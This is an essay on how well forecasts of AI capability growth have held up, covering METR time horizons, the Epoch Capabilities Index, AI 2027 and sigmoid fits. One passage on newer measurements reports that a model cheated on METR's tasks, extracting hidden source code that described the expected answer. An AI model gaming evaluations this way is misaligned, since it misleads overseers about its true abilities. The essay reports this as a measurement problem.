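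Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts. Hohle and Teigen (2015) argue in *Forecasting forecasts* that the latest forecast should normally be the best guess of the next one, because a forecaster who expects to revise upwards should do it now. The students in their study dampened the trend but still extended it. When told that a scientist had raised her forecast of sea-level rise from 20 cm to 40 cm, they expected her next forecast to be 50 cm on average. If a panel's revisions keep going in the same direction, its forecasts have been too conservative, but one revision isn't enough to show that.

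### Forecasts that were too high

Some forecasters have been about right, or too optimistic. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to forecast the end of that year. Here is how their median forecasts turned out, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
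| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

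These respondents were far from typical: most had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Even so, they forecast only about half of the actual revenue. Many wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, partly because they thought the score was on the steep part of an S-curve and would soon approach its maximum.

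*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress speeds up dramatically, went further and was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data, they raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. They are grading their own scenario, but the result isn't flattering. Todd likewise finds that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months.

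Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any.

### Do the resolved questions give a fair picture?

A defender of dampening can reply that this record is biased towards fast-moving benchmarks. People write questions about tests on which they expect interesting progress, and AI developers work hard to improve their scores on popular tests. Slower changes, such as those in the economy, get fewer questions, and those questions take longer to settle.

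Early results are also biased, because every clear miss before the deadline will be an underestimate. The best score so far can only go up, so a forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too low in January but can't be proved too high until December. The early results from LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon are therefore good evidence about those two questions, but counting them is a poor way to estimate how often experts are too low.

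Older tournaments support this reply. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The forecasts were too low for benchmarks but too high for computing power and the number of research papers. When he pooled the questions, he found no evidence of bias. However, some questions had little to do with AI capability, such as those about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

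The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced a similar split. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on four AI questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. But the same groups were much too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. They also failed to beat a forecast of no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't occur.

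So people don't underestimate every kind of technological progress. But the reply doesn't justify the experts' forecasts of AI capability, because most capability forecasts are about benchmarks and time horizons. It also doesn't explain the revenue forecasts, because revenue isn't a benchmark, and both the superforecasters and the much more optimistic AI Digest group underestimated it.

### Correcting twice

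Someone who dampens an expert's forecast may be making a correction that the expert has already made. Take the 80% time horizon again, starting from 1.5 hours in late April 2026. If it doubled every four months, it would go through two doublings by the end of the year and reach 6 hours. With a φ of 0.8 per four months, the two doublings shrink to 1.44. The right-hand column below cuts the growth in both forecasts by that same proportion:

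| Forecast for the end of 2026 | As it stands | Dampened |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation, doubling every four months | 6.0 h | 4.1 h |
| Median expert | 3.4 h | 2.7 h |

The dampened expert forecast is lower than the value METR had published by May 8. The median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours already matched an extrapolation dampened with a φ of about 0.7, so cutting it further was unjustified unless the experts had overlooked some reason for a slowdown.

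A mechanical extrapolation contains no such correction because it extends whatever growth rate it is given, so dampening it applies the correction only once. Whether even one correction improves the forecast depends on how well undampened extrapolations of AI capability have done. But a forecaster can also introduce a correction when choosing the growth rate. Someone who fits a line to all the data since 2019, instead of only the faster years since 2024, has already assumed a partial return to the earlier, slower pace. Averaging an extrapolation with an expert's forecast also dampens it. In the example above, the geometric average is 4.5 hours, close to the dampened extrapolation.

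Before adjusting a forecast, it helps to compare its implied doubling time with the one in recent data. If the implied doubling time is longer, the forecaster has already dampened growth, deliberately or not, and should be able to explain why. If it is shorter, as in *AI 2027*, the forecaster has assumed that growth will speed up, so moving the forecast back towards the trend wouldn't dampen it twice.

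## How have extrapolations of AI capability turned out so far?

Most undampened extrapolations of AI capability have been too low so far, and dampening would have made them worse. The main exception is a forecast that assumed doubling times would keep getting shorter, which predicted faster progress than occurred. The record is short, though, since METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, and nearly all the evidence comes from software and mathematics.

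### A backtest on METR's time horizons

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, gives their faster estimate as one doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points. A forecaster at the time could have defended a doubling time of either four or seven months.

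The calculation below starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model at that point, which has a time horizon of 60 minutes in the figures that METR (2026) published in January. Anthropic released it on February 24, 2025, and released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, 11.4 months later. The forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6 are simple arithmetic:

- With a doubling time of seven months, 11.4 months is 1.62 doublings. Since 2^1.62 is 3.1, the forecast is 3.1 hours.
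- With a φ of 0.8 per doubling, the first doubling shrinks to 0.8, and the remaining 0.62 shrinks to 0.62 × 0.64 = 0.40. Together they make 1.20 doublings, or 2.3 hours.
- With a doubling time of four months, 11.4 months is 2.84 doublings, or 7.2 hours.

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR measured about 12 hours. The same steps give forecasts for two models that came out in between. All figures are in hours, and φ applies once per doubling period.

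| | GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Seven months, φ = 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Four months | 2.5 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Four months, φ = 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| METR's measurement | 3.6 | 5.3 | about 12 |
| 95% interval | 2.0–8.0 | 2.8–12.2 | 5–66 |

Every forecast was too low for every model, and dampening lowered each one further. The time horizon had to double about every 3.2 months to get from 60 minutes to 12 hours. The choice of doubling time mattered more than whether the forecast was dampened. The long-run trend without dampening still gave a lower forecast than the recent trend with dampening.

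A longer test gives a more mixed result. METR puts the time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. Extrapolating from there to February 2026 gives 1.8 hours with a seven-month doubling time and 24 hours with a four-month one. The 24-hour forecast is twice the actual figure, as the average doubling time over the period was about four and a half months. But dampening the seven-month trend with a φ of 0.8 lowers its forecast from 1.8 hours to 22 minutes, even further below the actual figure. Nobody could have made these forecasts in 2023, because METR hadn't yet invented the measure.

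### What weakens the test

The measurements are extremely imprecise. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show the limit of its abilities. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying that the measurement really is that noisy. The interval includes the four-month forecast of 7.2 hours but excludes both seven-month forecasts. The starting point is also uncertain. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was really 106 minutes, the top of its own interval, the undampened seven-month forecast rises to 5.4 hours, which is just inside the interval for Opus 4.6.

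Ending the test with Claude Opus 4.6 may also overstate growth. Lee notes that its time horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released two months earlier. If the test ends with GPT-5.2 instead, at about 6 hours, the four-month forecast of 5.2 hours looks nearly right.

METR also changed its tasks along the way. In January 2026 it expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its two estimates for GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Higher values at the end and lower ones at the start make the line steeper:

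| Doubling time in days | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the models before GPT-4. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. Progress had looked slower on the old suite. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

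On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12. The 60-minute figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet predates the correction.

Another weakness is that most of the human times for long tasks are estimates. METR had timed people on only five of the new suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more. One of the original METR study's main authors concedes that if the estimates are systematically off, METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025. If people needed only half the estimated time for long tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 would have a time horizon of 6 hours, and the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would rise from 3.2 to 4.4 months, which is a big change but still far from seven months.

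Even with perfect measurements, the backtest would cover only one series over one year, with the three models tested on the same tasks. Farmer and Lafond could average over 53 technologies, so an unusually good year for one technology had little effect on their results. The backtest makes a slowdown in 2025 unlikely, but it can't show how often dampening would help if AI development were repeated many times.

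### Newer measurements

METR's old tasks became too easy in 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon was much longer when such runs counted as successes than when they counted as failures.

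METR then added harder tasks and published new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), Faisal relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

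For September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the backtest's forecast with a seven-month doubling time gives a time horizon of 6.1 hours, or 3.4 with dampening. The forecast with a four-month doubling time gives 24 hours, or 5.8 with dampening. A φ of 0.8 per doubling limits total growth to four doublings, so in February 2025 either dampened forecast would have ruled out a time horizon above 16 hours at any date. The best models passed 16 hours about a year and a half later.

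Kwa and colleagues' trend, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months, also pointed to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours by the end of 2027 even if it doubled only every seven months.

One dampened forecast specific enough to check is a scenario in *METR Time Horizons*, in which growth slows during 2026 and returns to seven-month doublings by the end of the year. If the estimated doubling time of 3.6 months is right, this slowdown had not begun by the time of METR's update. However, a doubling time is an average over many models, so a recent change would take a while to show.

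The growth rate is very different on some other tests. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning first. Across 43 benchmarks, GPT-5.5 was 50% reliable on questions that take people about three minutes, and the time horizon of frontier models on this measure has doubled only about once a year since 2019. A forecaster who applied METR's rate here would have predicted far too much growth. The forecast would have needed a longer doubling time rather than dampening, because growth was slower but still exponential.

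### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI draws on many more benchmarks than METR's suite, and extrapolations of it have done well. Ho and colleagues tested how well a straight line fitted in September 2024 would have predicted the following year. Its predictions were slightly too low, probably because developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Dampening the line would have increased the error. The error was small even though Ho and colleagues deliberately chose the worst date for the forecast.

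The acceleration they found in April 2024 is less certain, because their method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

In late 2025 they also projected the trend three years ahead. At 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), the best score would rise from GPT-5's 2.65 to about 4.4 in October 2028. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 or 1.97 on their scale, depending on the version, and is 20 ECI points below GPT-5, so 0.55 units is about 13 to 16 ECI points.

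Results since then have been within that range or slightly above it. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. A forecaster who dampened 14 points with a φ of 0.8 per year would have expected 11.2 points in the first year, about 5 fewer than the 16.4 reported for OpenAI. That difference corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon.

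A second check uses Ho and colleagues' formula for converting capability into time horizons. Their projection was 8.6 hours for February 2026 and 28 hours for September. The measured time horizons were about 12 and 40 hours, so both projected values were around 30% too low. That gap is only about half a doubling, or roughly two months of progress, and is well within METR's measurement error.

These results don't independently confirm the backtest, because both measures rely heavily on the same models and similar kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes it easy to train models on them. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth metric, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Extrapolations of the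 faster trend may therefore hold for work that is easy to check but overshoot for other work.

### Where dampening would have helped

*AI 2027* assumed that each doubling of AI time horizons would take less time than the one before. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, read the scenario's curve as showing an 80% time horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes when it came out that August, so the time horizon would have had to double about every six weeks for the rest of the year to reach 4 hours. By METR's measurements at the time, the best models had an 80% time horizon of around half an hour at the end of 2025.

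Another commenter pointed out that in the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified reached 85% by the end of August 2025. The actual best score was about 64% when the scenario appeared and had risen to 75% by that date, roughly half the expected gain.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded progress at 65% of the forecast pace at first and later at about 75%, which implies longer delays for events forecast further ahead. At 75%, something the scenario placed one year ahead takes 16 months, and something it placed two years ahead takes 32 months. Shrinking the projected growth would have corrected this, but the forecast only needed to be reduced from superexponential to ordinary exponential growth. Assuming a lengthening doubling time would have overcorrected.

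Early in 2025, Greenblatt saw reasonably compelling arguments that AI would progress very fast that year, perhaps reaching a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August. It didn't, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the 8-hour time horizon about six months after August.

*AI 2027* may turn out to be more accurate than these grades suggest. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as writing in November 2026 that the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, seems to be coming "in 2027 after all". The most influential new evidence was METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic, but Anthropic had removed the most important data from it.

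### Benchmarks and real work

All these tests compare forecast benchmark results with actual ones. In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared benchmark results and forecasts with data on how AI performs inside AI companies. He estimates that AI's 80% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes with 80% reliability, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Time horizons calculated from ECI scores are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. He also argues that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

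Part of the large gap in level is expected. METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

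Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace human workers, because its tasks are unrealistic and its human completion times come from a small, biased sample of people. These are good reasons not to read a 40-hour time horizon as a week of office work, but they don't imply that growth will slow. A test that is too easy could overstate time horizons by the same factor every year, which would leave the growth rate unchanged. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found very different time horizons but similar exponential trends.

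Naam's claim about growth is more relevant to dampening, and it rests on OpenAI alone, since Google published figures for only one period. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that its coding agents completed on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents succeeded at 4-to-8-hour tasks more often than they had at 2-to-4-hour tasks in March. So in this range, the length of task they could do at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

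Fitting METR's kind of curve through the two points for each month gives a 50% time horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The same curves give an 80% time horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, a doubling time of about a year and a half. These estimates are rough, because each curve is based on only two points and 15-minute tasks are far outside the range those points cover. Still, they suggest how Naam can find slow growth in data that also show rapid improvement, since agents got much better at long tasks while their reliability on short ones improved less.

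High reliability is hard to measure in real work because some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as unclear instructions from a researcher or a broken tool. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain. Benchmarks have the same problem. The METR author points out that if 2% of the tasks are broken, no model can reach 99% reliability at any task length.

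According to iXBT, OpenAI warns that employees may also have given the agents different work as the models improved. The figures understate the agents' progress if employees handed over harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if they learned which tasks suit an agent. The kind of work matters, because agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models.

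Naam's article has had little published criticism so far. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* uses the article's main chart to answer a critic who had cited METR's trend and the ECI as evidence that very powerful AI is close. On the rough figures above, the gap is widening, since even five months is longer than METR's 3.6, but seven months of data from one company can't establish a trend.

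A gap in level and a gap in growth have very different effects on a forecast date. The ECI-based estimate of the 80% time horizon for OpenAI's models is already about 9 hours. Suppose that a forecaster accepts Naam's 16 minutes instead and wants to know when it will reach 8 hours, a full working day. This takes 4.9 doublings from October 2026:

| Doubling time | 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours |
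|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's trend) | Spring 2028 |
| 5 months (OpenAI's tasks at 50%) | Late 2028 |
| 7 months (METR's original trend) | Summer 2029 |
| 19 months (OpenAI's tasks at 80%) | Mid-2034 |

If real work improves as fast as the benchmarks, a 33-fold gap delays the date by about a year and a half. If the 80% figures describe the true growth rate, the delay is nearly eight years. Even the later forecast assumes a constant doubling time, so it includes no dampening.

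## Can the trend itself tell us when it will slow?

A slowdown shows up in a trend only after it has begun. Until then, curves that will soon level off fit the data about as well as curves that won't, so the choice between them depends on the forecaster's assumptions. Someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend can still use its age to guess how long it will last. That guess supports mild dampening of the average forecast, but not of the most likely one.

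### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

A logistic curve's percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of its ceiling it has reached, so growth has slowed by 1% at 1% of the ceiling and by 10% at 10%. This slight slowing is the only information about the ceiling in the early data.

Suppose that a time horizon has risen from 1 hour to 16 hours over the past 16 months. All three of these curves pass through both points:

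| Months since the start | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 (today) | 24 | 32 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 4,096 |
| Ceiling of 320 hours | 1 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 16 | 57 | 150 | 300 |
| Ceiling of 32 hours | 1 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 9.5 | 16 | 27 | 31 | 32 |

The lowest curve reaches its inflection point today and will never double again. But over the past 16 months it differs from the exponential by at most 22%, because it starts with a shorter doubling time (3.2 months instead of 4). That difference is smaller than the usual error of a time horizon, which METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models.

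A real slowdown would take a while to detect. If the doubling time lengthened from four months to eight today, the time horizon in eight months would be 32 hours instead of 64. That gap is no larger than the usual error in one measurement. Comparing several models on the same tasks would help a little, because their measurements share some errors.

Perfect measurements might not help either. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a curve that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, and only then slows. On such a curve, past growth would be exactly the same for every ceiling above twice the current level. Similarly, the first buyers of a new product are enthusiasts, and forecasters may learn nothing from their behaviour about how many cautious people will follow. In a simulated epidemic with two groups of people, two sets of assumptions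 about immunity and incubation produced the same case numbers for 18 days and widely different numbers after that.

Sigmoids fitted before the true inflection point also tend to underestimate the ceiling. The fit usually places the inflection point close to the present, and since that point lies at half the ceiling, the fitted ceiling ends up near twice the current level, as in the bottom row of the table. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a paper from July 2020 that fitted a logistic curve to the COVID-19 pandemic and predicted 14 million infections worldwide. The true number was at least ten times as high. Forecasters have also predicted an imminent peak in world oil production for decades, while production kept rising.

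People can make this mistake without fitting a curve. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United Nations has repeatedly forecast that countries' falling birth rates would soon level off, but they mostly kept falling at the same pace.

Knowing more about the growth process reduces the error. In one experiment, Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve 500 times, each time from five noisy points on its early part. On average, their estimates were 12% too low when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 4% too high when they already knew it. The test was easy, though, because it ruled out any ceiling above twice the true one. They advise treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower limit, unless there is reason to think that growth slows sharply early on.

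### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

The best-known attempt to find a bend in the AI trend is by Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They took METR's time horizons for 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted

time horizon = γ · σ(δ₁ · date + δ₂)

where σ is the logistic curve and γ is the ceiling. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a sigmoid and reported that its inflection point lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at June 6, 2025, eight months before they published. The mean squared error of their curve was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. In minutes, that is a typical error of about 5 for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential.

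This comparison is weak evidence for the sigmoid, for several reasons, most of which Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They measured the error on the same 15 models they used to fit the curve, so the test involves no forecasting. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two. An exponential is a sigmoid with an infinitely high ceiling, so the sigmoid can't do worse if both are fitted in the same way.

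The two curves were fitted differently, and this probably matters most. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in raw time, and then scored both curves by that standard. Suppose a curve gives half the true time horizon for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-4's time horizon is about 4 minutes, so the error is 2 minutes, or 4 when squared. GPT-5's is about 140 minutes on the tasks they used, so the error is 70 minutes, or 4,900 when squared. GPT-5 therefore counts over 1,200 times as much as GPT-4, and a handful of models from 2025 determine almost the whole result.

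METR's line was also at a disadvantage with those models because it was a single fit through all the years, and growth had been faster since 2024 than over the whole period. The line therefore probably ran too low at the end, which may explain some of its large error. A fairer test would also have fitted an exponential to raw time, but Ge and colleagues don't report such a fit.

Their text doesn't give the height of the ceiling, but it can be estimated roughly from the inflection date. The best time horizon rose from about 1 hour in February 2025 to 2.3 hours in August, so it was around 1.8 hours at the inflection in early June. The ceiling is twice that, or about 3.6 hours. It can't be much above 5 hours, because a curve with a higher ceiling would miss GPT-5's time horizon by more than the reported error allows.

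| | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Approximate ceiling of the sigmoid | 3.6 h |
| The same ceiling, adjusted for METR's new tasks | 5.6 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (old tasks) | 4.8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (new tasks) | about 12 h |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (newest tasks) | about 40 h |

The new tasks raised METR's figure for GPT-5 by 55%, and the adjustment uses that increase. The later models settle the matter, but the first two don't, because the intervals around their measurements are wide enough to include the ceiling. Ge and colleagues' paper leaves out Claude Opus 4.5, although METR had published its figure for that model by January 2026, a few weeks before the paper came out. The paper is first in Astral Codex Ten's "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of the solar forecasts.

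The ridicule is only partly fair. Ge and colleagues write that they want "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", not to make a rigorous forecast, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. But they also claim in the abstract that the data don't support exponential growth, and a later version for the machine-learning conference ICML is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Showing that a sigmoid fits the data is enough to show that the forecasts are fragile, but not that growth isn't exponential.

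### Two technologies multiplied together

Ge and colleagues had a second argument, which gives a reason for the bend. They think that AI capability has two components. Base models improved quickly while developers scaled up data and model size, and then levelled off because further scaling became too expensive. Training models to reason then provided a second burst of growth, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Their model multiplies the two:

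time horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The model gives base ability and reasoning ability separate sigmoids, and sets reasoning to zero for AI systems without it. It multiplies the two because reasoning is useless without a good base model and adds more to a better one. Fitted to METR's data, it puts the inflection point at November 21, 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning.

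They also proved a theorem about what happens when many such technologies are multiplied together. In simplified form, capability at time x is

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

There are k technologies with inflection points α apart, where α is at least 2. Before the first inflection point, all k grow exponentially, and f grows like e^(kx). Each technology stops contributing to growth after it passes its inflection point, so the overall growth rate falls step by step. By the time the last one passes its inflection point, f is at least a quarter of its final value.

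Suppose four technologies would each double capability every year, with inflection points in years 3, 6, 9 and 12. Capability grows by about four doublings a year until year 3, three until year 6, two until year 9 and one until year 12. After that, it hardly grows.

The theorem illustrates well how growth can slow gradually without any single technology hitting its limit at an obvious moment. But the plateau follows from assuming a fixed number of technologies. If engineers keep adding new ones, as they did with computer chips, growth can continue. The theorem also implies that growth slows from the first inflection point onwards, whereas METR's doubling time got shorter after 2024. The fitted model avoids this problem by introducing reasoning late, a feature the theorem leaves out.

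The fit provides little additional evidence. At most seven of the 15 models were trained to reason, and the inflection point for reasoning lay beyond all of the data, where fitted sigmoids are least reliable. The reported errors are also hard to interpret:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Base × reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 |
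| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 |

Ge and colleagues take the gap between 204 and 2,875 as a sign that sigmoids are more plausible than exponentials. However, the version with two exponentials contains METR's exponential as a special case (γ₂ = 0), so it should be able to fit at least as well. It did eight times worse because Ge and colleagues fitted these models to the results of individual tasks but scored them on squared error in minutes.

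This model's forecasts stay close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026, then level off. The trend gives a time horizon of roughly 5 hours for that month, but the best AI systems had passed 16 hours by then. So the forecasts were too low even before the predicted plateau.

Ge and colleagues conclude that exponential progress will end unless there is another breakthrough as big as reasoning, and that only knowledge of the field can show whether to expect one. This is the most useful part of their argument because it turns the dispute about curves into a question about how often AI researchers find new ways to make progress.

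### Other curves fit equally well

A more careful comparison, by Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, supports the modest version of Ge and colleagues' claim. Moss fitted four shapes to METR's newer data in the same way and with the same statistical model, which estimates the difficulty of each task along with the ability of each AI system. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differ:

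| Shape | Time horizon reaches one month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 |
| Power law (can bend either way) | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 |
| Superexponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 |
| Levels off at a ceiling | almost never | |

A METR staff member objected that Moss had left out the oldest models, and guessed that exponential or slightly faster growth would fit the full data best. Moss repeated the analysis with all the models, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

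The data are therefore compatible with a ceiling but don't favour one. The power law could have bent downwards, but it bent upwards. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the initial assumption, so the data provide almost no information about when it would be.

Epoch AI used a test closer to real forecasting. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each series, predicted the next six months, then repeated this with later cut-offs. On the three metrics that sped up, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But none of the eight curves had a ceiling and only two could represent a slowdown, so the test was better at detecting an acceleration than a slowdown.

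Epoch AI divides the models the same way as Ge and colleagues, and both say that reasoning made progress faster. Their accounts are compatible up to mid-2026 but have different implications for later years, and neither fit can show which is right.

### When the scale bends

A bend in the chart could also come from the scale used to measure task difficulty. METR's method assumes that every doubling of the human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rises by nearly the same amount with each doubling. Their version predicted results on tasks not used to fit it, and did so better than METR's method on all 12 measures they tried, with the clearest gains for models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

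Suppose that getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes five times as much improvement as getting from 3 minutes to 30. An AI developer that improves its models at a steady pace might then take three months for the first tenfold increase and 15 months for the second. On METR's chart, growth would seem to slow sharply.

The leading models crossed this flat stretch between GPT-4 (about 4 minutes, March 2023) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025). Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that the flat stretch can't explain much of the faster growth since 2024 on METR's chart. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's published time horizons (R² = 0.996), because METR had drawn a straight line through the flat stretch and so came close to measuring ability itself. Nguyen and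 Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a different feature of the method, a mistake METR corrected in March, did make growth look faster than it was. The mistake tended to lower the 50% time horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones.

The scale could distort the trend more as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at about 30 hours, and they see no reason for the relationship to stay straight beyond that. If tasks that take a month are much harder for AI than tasks that take a week, the chart will bend even if progress continues at the same pace. If they are only slightly harder, the time horizon will jump. Before treating a bend as evidence of a slowdown, a forecaster should check whether it also appears on measures that don't depend on human time, such as the ECI.

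That check also has limits. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that the ECI and the time horizon are both only rough indicators of what is really happening.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

A trend's age might help predict when it will slow, even if the shape of its curve doesn't. Under Lindy's Law, an unexplained trend should last about as long again as it already has. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with two geysers, one that last erupted 100,000 years ago and one that last erupted ten minutes ago. Even a visitor who knows nothing about geysers should expect the second to erupt sooner.

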